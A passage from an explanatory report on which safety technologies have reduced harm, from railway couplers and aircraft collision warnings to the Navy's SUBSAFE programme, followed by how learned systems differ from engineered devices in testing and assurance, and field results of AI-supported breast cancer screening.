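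Haddon-Cave's finding counts only against paperwork done badly, since he thought the same exercise done properly could have saved the aircraft. Records and procedures often control hazards directly. In the English hospital described by Redwood and colleagues, nurses signed electronically for each dose they gave, and missing signatures accounted for 36 of the 73 incidents that involved the software. When a signature was missing, nurses on the next shift could not always tell whether the patient had received the drug, and some assumed not and gave a second dose.

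An auditor can test whether a record protects anyone by asking how it would look if the protection had failed. If a nurse forgets to sign for a dose, the gap is visible and a colleague can ask about it. But a surgical team that skips the checks and ticks the boxes produces the same form as a team that did them properly, so the auditor has to watch some operations. This takes far more work than collecting forms, and people behave better when watched, although the teams that Levy's researchers observed still left out most of the checklist.

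## Which safety technologies have reduced harm, and what do they share?

Many safety technologies have disappointed, but nobody knows what share of them fail, because no census lists every safety technology that organisations have adopted with a reliable estimate of its effect on harm. Writers rely on well-known cases, and failures become well known more easily because they lead to inquiries and lawsuits. If 50 of 1,000 technologies failed, and researchers wrote about 40 of those but only 20 of the 950 that succeeded, two thirds of the published cases would be failures, although the true failure rate would be 5%. Well-known cases can also overrepresent successes, because manufacturers advertise them and quietly withdraw devices that do nothing.

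Long-run falls in transport death rates suggest that something has worked. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. American road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to less than 1.3 in 2023. *The Safe System Approach and technology* (Booker, Dolce and Obi, 2024) reports that road deaths in the World Health Organization's European region have fallen by 36% since 2010.

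No single device accounts for these falls. Over the same decades, airlines gained more reliable engines and trained pilots in simulators, while governments rebuilt roads and tightened drink-driving laws. Booker and colleagues concede that the effect of technology is difficult to separate from the rest, and note that the United States has one of the worst road death rates among rich countries despite its access to technology. Better evidence comes from devices aimed at one kind of accident that officials count separately.

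### Railway couplers

American railway workers once joined wagons by hand. A man stood between two wagons as they came together, guided an iron link into its socket with one hand and dropped in a pin with the other. If he was slow, the wagons could crush him. An automatic coupler locks when the wagons meet, and a worker can release it without stepping between them.

Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, recounts that the railways were supposed to comply by 1898 but won an extension to 1900. The following rates per 1,000 employees come from the tables in the International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, a report from the 1920s:

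| Year | Coupling deaths | Coupling injuries | All deaths | All reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 0.50 | 12.9 | 3.12 | 36 |
| 1902 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 42 |
| 1907 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 2.71 | 52 |
| 1914 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.87 | 95 |

The death rate from coupling railway vehicles fell by 80% between 1893 and 1914. Most of the fall came by 1902, as the share of vehicles with automatic couplers rose from a quarter to 98%, which is consistent with the couplers preventing deaths. The rate then rose by half in five years, which is harder to explain. The International Labour Office attributes the rise to growth in traffic and employment, but deaths also rose per employee and per train-mile.

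Reported injuries of all kinds nearly tripled, partly because regulators began in 1910 to count accidents in workshops and other places away from the trains. The couplers would have looked like a failure to anyone who considered only that total.

Increases in other dangers may have offset some of the gain. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates for trainmen, the workers most exposed to coupling and braking accidents. Between 1889 and 1901, their deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per 1,000. Deaths connected with braking fell from 3.25 to 2.03, as air brakes spared men from walking along the roofs of moving wagons. But deaths from all causes fell only from 8.52 to 7.35. By subtraction, deaths from other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54, which cancelled nearly half of the gain. Busier lines could explain this rise. Better brakes may also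 have encouraged railways to run longer and faster trains, as Rasmussen's model would predict, though the figures cannot show whether they did.

Instead of automatic couplers, British railway workers used a shunting pole, which let them lift a coupling on or off while standing beside a goods wagon. The pole did about as well as the couplers or better, depending on which workers are counted. The International Labour Office puts British coupling deaths at 0.02 per 1,000 employees just before the First World War, far below the American rate. Aldrich counts only men who worked on trains, and finds almost equal rates in the two countries in 1901, at 0.74 and 0.78.

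### Warnings that the ground is near

Many airline passengers have died in undamaged aircraft that the crew flew into a hill or the sea, usually in darkness or cloud. In the late 1960s, the engineer Don Bateman developed the ground-proximity warning system, which uses radio waves to measure an aircraft's height above the ground directly below. If that height falls too fast, a recorded voice tells the pilots to pull up.

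The US Federal Aviation Administration required ground proximity warning systems on large airliners after a TWA jet hit a ridge in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. In 2006 the agency said that no passenger had since died in this kind of crash aboard a large jet in American airspace.

Crashes in which crews unknowingly fly into the ground or water became very rare, and the cockpit warning probably deserves much of the credit, though not all of it, because air traffic controllers gained their own low-altitude alarm in the same decade. Some of these crashes still happened. In 1978 a National Airlines jet descended into the water near Pensacola, Florida, and three passengers drowned. The cockpit warning had sounded, but the flight engineer switched it off, and the captain took the silence to mean that he had corrected the problem. In 1997 a Korean Air jumbo jet hit a hill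 on Guam, an American territory, and 228 people died. The controllers' alarm should have alerted them, but the FAA had restricted it there to reduce false alarms.

The original ground proximity warning system could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, got a warning about 12 seconds before it hit a mountainside, and 159 people died. An improved version, introduced the next year, compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can give the crew about a minute's warning.

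### Two aircraft on a collision course

Airborne collision avoidance equipment is a last defence if air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they could meet, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Congress required it on larger airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, has estimated from models that the equipment cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about five.

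On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his collision alarm. It had also disabled his main telephone line, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

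The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's equipment issued an automatic instruction to climb, and the cargo jet's equipment issued one to descend. The Russian pilots obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the automatic ones. The cargo pilots followed their equipment's instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

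The equipment's advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. But the international guidance was not clear enough about whether pilots should follow the equipment or the controller, and the Tupolev's manuals were contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide in January 2001. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the equipment even if a controller tells them otherwise.

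The equipment also gives no escape instructions near the ground, where descending could be fatal. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The jet's crew had received a general traffic alert but were too low to receive escape instructions.

### Two accounts of what works

Safety engineers often rank safety measures by the hierarchy of controls. Removing a hazard comes first, then putting a guard between the hazard and people, with warnings and training lower down. Measures near the top should be more dependable because they keep working when people are tired or distracted. Leveson recounts that the first American safety standards, which Carl Hansen compiled in 1914, already required engineers to identify hazards and then find ways to eliminate them by design.

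The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a different account in *Nature* in 2008. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their three rules for judging whether technology is likely to solve a social problem:

- The technology should embody most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People should be able to judge its results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
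- Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three conditions and work reliably even in a badly run health system. Teaching children to read doesn't meet any of them well, because the result depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and no method has proved clearly better than the others.

The table applies both accounts to two successes and two disappointments:

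| Technology | Place in the hierarchy | Sarewitz and Nelson's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic couplers | Remove most of the need to stand between wagons | Meet all three | Coupling deaths fell by 80% |
| Ground-proximity warning | Warns people | Meets all three, if pilots respond | Such crashes became very rare |
| Antilock brakes | Engineered control | Seemed to meet all three in tests | Fatal crashes barely changed |
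| Hospital bed alarms | Warn people | Fail on cause and effect | No clear reduction in falls |

As a forecast, the hierarchy is right about the couplers and the bed alarms and wrong about the other two. It also puts antilock brakes and stability control at the same level, though only stability control sharply reduced deaths. In fairness, the hierarchy ranks different measures against the same hazard, and nobody can remove the mountains. So engineers can use it to decide what to try first, but not to predict which devices will succeed. Even for a single hazard, the ranking can mislead, as the shunting pole shows.

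The ground-proximity warning works because two trained pilots are already at the controls when it sounds, the instruction is specific, and climbing is almost always the right response. A bed alarm, by contrast, often brings a nurse too late to prevent the fall.

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules sort the four cases better, but only with hindsight. In 1990 an engineer could reasonably have said that antilock brakes met the rule on cause and effect, because they stopped cars from skidding and skidding caused crashes. Only years of crash records showed how much this reasoning left out.

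Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) try to make the judgement more systematic in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores so that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Multiplying the scores meets their conditions. If experts in 1990 had given antilock brakes 0.9 on each of the three rules, the result would have been 0.73. If later crash data lowered the score for cause and effect to 0.3, the result would drop to 0.24. The formula makes the disagreement visible, but the answer still depends on knowing how the device will work in use.

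Almudi and colleagues also argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a standard technical core or a body of theory to guide him. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising options.

Both accounts leave out whether the people who must pay for a device also gain from it. Aldrich notes that the new couplers and brakes raised productivity as well as safety, and American railways had begun installing them before Congress acted. Neither account would have helped anyone find the missing rule at Überlingen, because that gap was in the instructions to pilots.

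### The American submarine programme

The United States Navy changed its hardware and its organisation together after the submarine *Thresher* sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy* (Sullivan, 2003) describes the likely sequence. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks. The Navy had inspected 145 of about 3,000 similar joints during the submarine's last overhaul and found 14% of them substandard, which implies more than 400 substandard joints in total.

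The resulting programme, SUBSAFE, set new design requirements for keeping water out and for getting a flooded submarine back to the surface. It also divided authority over the work so that a manager with a deadline cannot waive a requirement alone. One office sets the technical requirements, another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits compliance. Workers sign for each job, and the Navy keeps the test records for the life of the submarine. SUBSAFE's auditors also examine installed equipment and watch work in progress, unlike the inspectors who only read forms.

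Sixteen American submarines sank outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the oversight committee of the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, reports that the Navy lost no submarine certified under the programme in the next 50 years. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, was not certified.

This comparison overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier period includes much more primitive submarines. Between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines. One sank after a fire and another after a collision, which the programme is not meant to prevent, so only the *Thresher* is relevant. If such losses had continued at a rate of one in 18 years, the Navy would have expected about 2.8 in the next 50 years, with about a 6% chance (e^−2.8) of having none. That is encouraging but far from conclusive,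 especially since a rate based on one sinking is very uncertain. Because SUBSAFE does not cover fire, its record also excludes the *Miami*, a submarine the Navy scrapped after an arsonist badly damaged it in a shipyard in 2012.

The organisation itself needed maintenance. Sullivan reports that reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people had started to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy discovered this through audits and component failures, before it lost another submarine. This is better evidence for auditing than the record of submarine losses, because it shows that audits found a real weakness.

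SUBSAFE had advantages that few hospitals or warehouses have. It concentrates on one hazard, the Navy can refuse to let a submarine dive, and everyone involved knows how dangerous flooding is. A company could copy the audits and the independent safety office. But the Navy introduced the new equipment, records and offices at about the same time, so it is unclear from its record how much the audits or the safety office would achieve without the better pipes and valves.

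## How do learned systems differ from engineered safety devices?

The forklift sensor from the earlier examples could follow a written rule, such as "stop the truck if anything is within two metres". It could also be a learned system, which is software that engineers fit to data instead of writing rules for it. They would collect thousands of warehouse photographs, label the ones that contain people, and let a program adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. The resulting program is called a classifier because it sorts inputs into categories, in this case "person" and "no person".

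The learned version could well be the better product. A distance rule stops the truck for every pallet, and drivers may switch off a sensor that interrupts them all day. A camera that recognises people lets them drive up to the pallet. But engineers know much less about how such a detector will behave than they know about, say, a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a tank passes a set limit:

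| | Relief valve | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Opens at a stated pressure | Recognises people, which nobody can define in pixels |
| Knowledge of errors | How the part sticks, wears and breaks | How often it was wrong on a sample of pictures |
| Threats from new surroundings | A fairly short list, such as ice and corrosion | Anything that changes the picture |
| Response to a slightly different input | Nearly the same | Occasionally the opposite |
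| Effect of use on later behaviour | Wear | Can distort the data for the next version |
| Design changes | Reach one valve at a time | Can reach every copy overnight |
| Identical copies | Share design faults but wear differently | Make the same mistake on the same picture |

### Nobody can write down what a person looks like

An engineer can check a valve by raising the pressure and watching when it opens, and she can work out what a written rule will do by reading it. She can do neither with a learned system that detects people in pictures, because no document lists which of all possible pictures contain a person. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

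Engineers can still specify what the whole machine must not do. Khlaaf's example is an automated car that must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or turn harder than a stated limit. That requirement doesn't mention pixels, and engineers can test it on a track.

But such lists are seldom complete. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. A warehouse manager may assume, for example, that the sensor will recognise somebody kneeling to pick up a box. The paper proposes using large AI models to draft the missing requirements, and logical checks, test data and human reviewers to establish which are valid. For now this is a research agenda. Gaps in the specification make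 the system less predictable, because engineers can test only the requirements that someone has identified.

Without a definition to check against, engineers measure how often the detector agrees with the labels. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts, such as valves, fail at random, at rates engineers have measured, while software failures are systematic, because a design fault causes the same failure whenever the right conditions return. The detector's error rate therefore depends on how often those conditions occur. Suppose 2% of the people in the test pictures are kneeling, and the detector recognises everyone who is standing but misses half of those who are kneeling. It would miss 1% of the people in the pictures, but 5% in a warehouse where a tenth of the people kneel.

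A single error rate can also hide which kind of error occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of an automated car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had intervened needlessly four times or missed four dangers. They show that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still be far too optimistic.

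### The same detector in a different place

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a learned system was fitted to and the cases it meets in use. Suppose a factory has a learned detector that looks for cracks in photographs of welds. It flags 90% of cracked welds and 1% of sound ones, and 2% of the factory's welds are cracked. A second factory buys the same detector, but cracks there are ten times rarer:

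| Per 100,000 welds | First factory | Second factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 2,000 | 200 |
| Cracked and flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Sound but flagged | 980 | 998 |
| Share of flags that are true | 65% | 15% |

The detector is as accurate as before, but each flag is less likely to mark a real crack, just as a hospital alarm is less likely to signal a real emergency when emergencies are rare. The number of cracks it finds falls in proportion to the number present, but the work it creates for inspectors does not. Inspectors at the first factory examine about one sound weld for every two cracks they find, while those at the second examine five or six for every crack. If the second factory's inspectors start to skim the flagged photographs, the benefit will fall by more than nine tenths and will no longer be proportional to the number of cracks.

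Anyone who knew the second factory's crack rate could have predicted this table, and the same arithmetic applies to an X-ray machine with a fixed threshold. The effect of a change in the pictures themselves is much harder to predict. Suppose the second factory also uses a shinier steel, and the detector now flags 60% of cracks and 3% of sound welds. It would produce 3,114 flags, of which 120, or about 4%, would be real cracks. Unfamiliar conditions can also make a valve fail, but engineers know from physics to ask about temperature and corrosion. They have no similar list of everything in a photograph that might affect a learned detector.

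A learned model can give a very different output after a slight change in the input. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the flexibility that makes such models useful, which lets them imitate almost any relationship between inputs and outputs. If a valve opens at 10 bar and at 11, an engineer can assume that it will open at 10.5. A detector that recognises a woman four metres away and again at two metres will probably recognise her at three, but the engineer can't assume that it will.

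Handwritten software can fail just as abruptly. CrowdStrike's files worked until one lacked a wildcard, but the company's programmers could find the error and correct it. Nolte and colleagues note that the largest learned models have trillions of interacting numbers, too many for anyone to follow, so there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

Small errors can also grow once people are involved, so the harm may not be proportional to the original error. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) give the example of an operator who already has slight doubts about an AI system. A minor sensor glitch then affects the system's output, and he ignores a critical warning. They propose multiplying the usual risk estimate by a factor between 0 and 2 for how well the software, the operators and the organisation fit together. They illustrate this with a design for refuelling ships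 with liquid hydrogen, but they have no accident data from which to calculate the factor, so for now it is based on an expert's opinion.

### Data that the system helped to make

A valve's set pressure doesn't depend on what happened the last time it opened, but the next version of a learned system may depend on data that the present version helped to produce. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes this problem in software that predicts where crimes will occur. Police make more arrests in places they patrol heavily, and developers may then retrain the software on those arrests.

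Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If the police use those records to forecast crime and divide their patrols in the same ratio, and every patrol records about the same number of offences, next year's records will again show a ratio of about 60 to 40. The forecast will look accurate every year, and no one will be able to tell from the records that the districts have equal amounts of crime.

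A safety device can erase the evidence of whether it was right to intervene. When a forklift stops and nobody gets hurt, the detector may have prevented an injury or stopped the truck for nothing. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction. If engineers labelled every uneventful stop as a false alarm, retraining the detector on those labels could make the truck less likely to stop for the people it had been protecting. Pre-sale tests cannot reveal such effects because the data that cause them do not exist yet.

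### One update for every truck

A company that improves a valve has to replace the old ones gradually, so it may notice a fault in the new design before it has replaced many. The maker of a learned detector can send a new version to ten thousand trucks in one night. This delivers corrections quickly, but it can also spread a new fault to every truck before anyone notices it. Retraining a detector to recognise kneeling people changes numbers that also affect how it recognises standing people, so engineers can't assume the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

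The organisation using a learned system may not control its updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company owns and may change without notice. Aircraft software, by contrast, is not changed after certification.

Shared software also limits the benefit of extra copies. If a detector misses one person in 100, a second copy using the same camera will normally miss the same person, so the pair still misses one in 100. Two detectors with independent errors would miss one in 10,000. This is an extreme form of common-cause failure, and it breaks the assumption that benefits grow with the number of devices. A second camera at another angle should help somewhat because it supplies a different picture, but engineers would have to measure how much.

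Commissioning a separate program from another team doesn't guarantee independence either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers cannot assume separately written programs fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish this at the very low failure rates aviation requires.

Shared errors also make harm across a fleet less predictable, because a faulty update or a new design of work jacket could affect every truck in the same week.

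### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose engineers test the forklift on *n* occasions when it ought to stop, and it stops every time. If the chance of failure on each occasion is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the detector fails less than once in 100 occasions. Supporting a claim of less than once in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

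Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would appear after 10 billion hours of testing, which is more than a million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

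Conventional software also has this problem, and it was the kind Butler and Finelli were writing about. But conventional programmers can supplement testing by inspecting the code and sometimes proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Khlaaf notes that many of these techniques do not transfer to learned models, so the case for safety has to rely more on test results.

The bound of 3/*n* also depends on assumptions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists the usual ones: every trial has the same chance of failure, and no trial affects another. Video can easily violate the second assumption. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 30 pictures of a person crossing an aisle in three seconds. If the detector tends to recognise or miss that person in all 30, then 3 million pictures amount to only 100,000 trials, and the engineers can claim a failure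 rate below one in 33,000 instead of one in a million. Salako and Muhammad therefore count decisions instead of pictures, and warn that even successive decisions are only roughly independent.

The assumption of a constant chance of failure no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the detector passes 3 million independent trials in dry warehouses, and the company then sends some of its trucks to cold stores, where frost on the lens makes the detector miss one person in 1,000. If cold stores account for 5% of use, the overall failure rate is at least 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times the bound of 1 in a million that the engineers correctly calculated for dry warehouses.

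Updates weaken the evidence because, strictly speaking, a new version has no record. A fleet that produces 10,000 independent trials a day needs 300 days to reach 3 million. If the maker updates the detector every month, each version gets about 300,000 trials, which support a claim no stronger than one failure in 100,000. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying over some of the earlier experience, but the assessor then needs good reason to believe that the update did not make the detector worse. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reports similar trade-offs for automated cars, where claims based on failure-free driving need enormous mileages and sound prior knowledge may help.

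### Does system safety still apply?

A company may be able to avoid 3 million trials if a second safeguard lets it accept a higher failure rate from the detector. Suppose a barrier keeps people out of the truck's path 99 times in 100. The detector is then needed only once in 100 times, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 would bring the combined rate down to one in a million. The detector would need only 30,000 trials without a failure. This assumes that the barrier and the detector fail independently, which is more plausible for a steel gate and a camera than for two cameras.

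Dobbe argues that developers should expect learned models to fail and should focus on preventing those failures from causing harm. He discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe's remedy is either to make the vision system detect such lorries or to restrict it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Engineers could impose that restriction without understanding the model's internal numbers.

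Kroll and colleagues also think that established system safety applies to AI systems, which they call "not so novel". Ordinary hardware has behaved in bizarre ways too. On one space shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit made one kind of electronic part behave like another, and the control modules read the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues argue that a belief that machine learning is unique has led developers to abandon requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must and must not do.

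Kroll and colleagues offer large internet services as a precedent, because these are complex and constantly changing but seldom go down. Their engineers agree beforehand how much downtime to tolerate, and delay new features if a service exceeds that limit. Kroll and colleagues admit that managers can override the limit, and that tolerating some failure differs from trying to eliminate harm. Another weakness of the precedent is that an outage is obvious within minutes, while a detector can miss people for months before one of them is hurt.

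Other researchers think that the established methods do not work for learned systems. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances safety engineering needs. It cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who says that machine learning breaks the "V-model", a standard procedure in which engineers divide the requirements for a system into requirements for ever smaller parts, then check each part and each combination as they assemble the whole. The procedure fails because nobody can divide a requirement such as "recognise people" into requirements for the separate numbers inside a model.

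Lee and colleagues object that the traditional safety case, the kind of written argument that the Nimrod's owners got badly wrong, relies on a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and tools people give it. A list of hazards from the design stage will therefore be incomplete.

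Many critics of the old methods want to adapt them, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probability, human operators and gradual drift. They propose safety cases that developers revise whenever tests reveal a new ability or somebody changes the model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends an existing assurance procedure to software that learns by trial and error. Under that procedure, a safety argument about a component is meaningless without reference to the system around it.

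Nolte and colleagues take a middle position, separating the difficulties that come from learning from those that don't. Any automated car will meet situations that its developers did not foresee, even if they wrote all its software by hand. Other problems are specific to learned models, such as wrong labels and training pictures that leave out some kinds of people.

They also note that engineers still lack a good way to connect a model's accuracy with the safety of the vehicle it controls, which matters for both camps. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles, assumes that somebody has already analysed the whole vehicle's safety, and gives no method for linking accuracy to safety. In the warehouse, this means that nobody can say how many injuries the company would prevent by raising the detector's accuracy from 98% to 99%, and any forecast of a proportional benefit is a guess.

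The established methods probably work better when people use the system more narrowly. Khlaaf recommends defining an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the forklift, these might be indoor aisles, good lighting and a maximum speed. Such a statement would have given somebody a reason to ask whether cold stores were included, though it would not have kept frost off the lens. She compares this approach to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. She considers risk assessment intractable for a general-purpose AI model with no such limits, because it has too many possible uses.

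On this evidence, system safety carries over well to a detector with one job in a known place. It carries over less fully to a general-purpose assistant, although a company can still apply it to each use and restrict what the assistant can do. Even Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's methods need changes for systems that developers specify through examples. They add that researchers have not yet linked particular governance practices to measured improvements in safety.

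## What happened when learned systems were used to prevent harm?

Hospitals and taxi companies have used learned systems long enough to produce field results. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where two generations of software with the same purpose had very different results.

### The first mammogram software

About five in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening turn out to have cancer, and a radiologist who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) all day will sometimes overlook a small tumour. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. American regulators approved it in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) recounts that early laboratory studies measured how well such programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. In 2001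 radiologists used the software for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

In the first large field study, Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software (NIH, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*, 2007). When radiologists used the software, they called back 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, but the software had no clear effect on the early detection of cancer. The team estimated that each additional diagnosis came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists rejected these findings, though prominent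 ones worried that colleagues were misusing the software.

Seven centres is a small sample, and their radiologists were still learning to use the software. Lehman and her co-workers addressed both objections in a study that compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

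Some of the radiologists worked both with and without the software, and they caught significantly fewer cancers with it (83.3% compared with 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, but other research offers a plausible explanation, having found that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible tumour when the software had not marked it. The same thing can happen with newer products. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

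Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would find only one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 of its false marks to find that cancer.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme, had a better result. Normally, two radiologists read every Swedish screening mammogram. In the AI group, a learned system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

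The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. But finding more cancers does not show that women are better off, since some of those cancers might never have caused symptoms. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

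Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University, the trial's own institution, describes this in *AI support in breast cancer screening* as 12% fewer, 82 cancers compared with 93. The difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that they miss fewer.

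The published sensitivities, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer in the following two years. The two groups should have had about the same number of tumours, so around 65 women in the comparison group probably had a similar cancer that nobody had yet discovered. The AI gave women an earlier diagnosis if those cancers turn up at later screenings, but led to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment if they never do. Sensitivity can't distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis because it counts every detected cancer as a success.

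In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers overdiagnosis the less likely explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which supports the panel's view. But the difference of 16 has a standard deviation of about 10 (√(43 + 59)), so it could be chance too.

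Nobody yet knows whether the AI procedure prevents deaths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Bloomberg that researchers use interval cancers as a "surrogate measure" because breast cancer deaths take so long to evaluate. *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the Straits Times article that carried the Bloomberg report, adds that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

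### Better software or a better procedure?

The American studies and the Swedish trial differ in more than the age of the software:

| | Older software in the United States | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Mammograms read with and without the software | One or two radiologists with AI, against two without |
| What the software does | Marks suspicious spots | Marks spots and decides how many people read the images |
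| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 with, 4.1 without | 6.4 with, 5.0 without |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% with, 87.3% without | 80.5% with, 73.8% without |
| Specificity (share of healthy women given a clear result) | 91.6% with, 91.4% without | 98.5% with, 98.5% without |
| Follow-up | Up to one year | Two years |
| Random assignment | No | Yes |

The sensitivities in the two columns are not comparable, because a longer follow-up gives missed cancers more time to appear. American radiologists also gave false alarms to about 8 in 100 healthy women, compared with 1.5 in 100 in Sweden.

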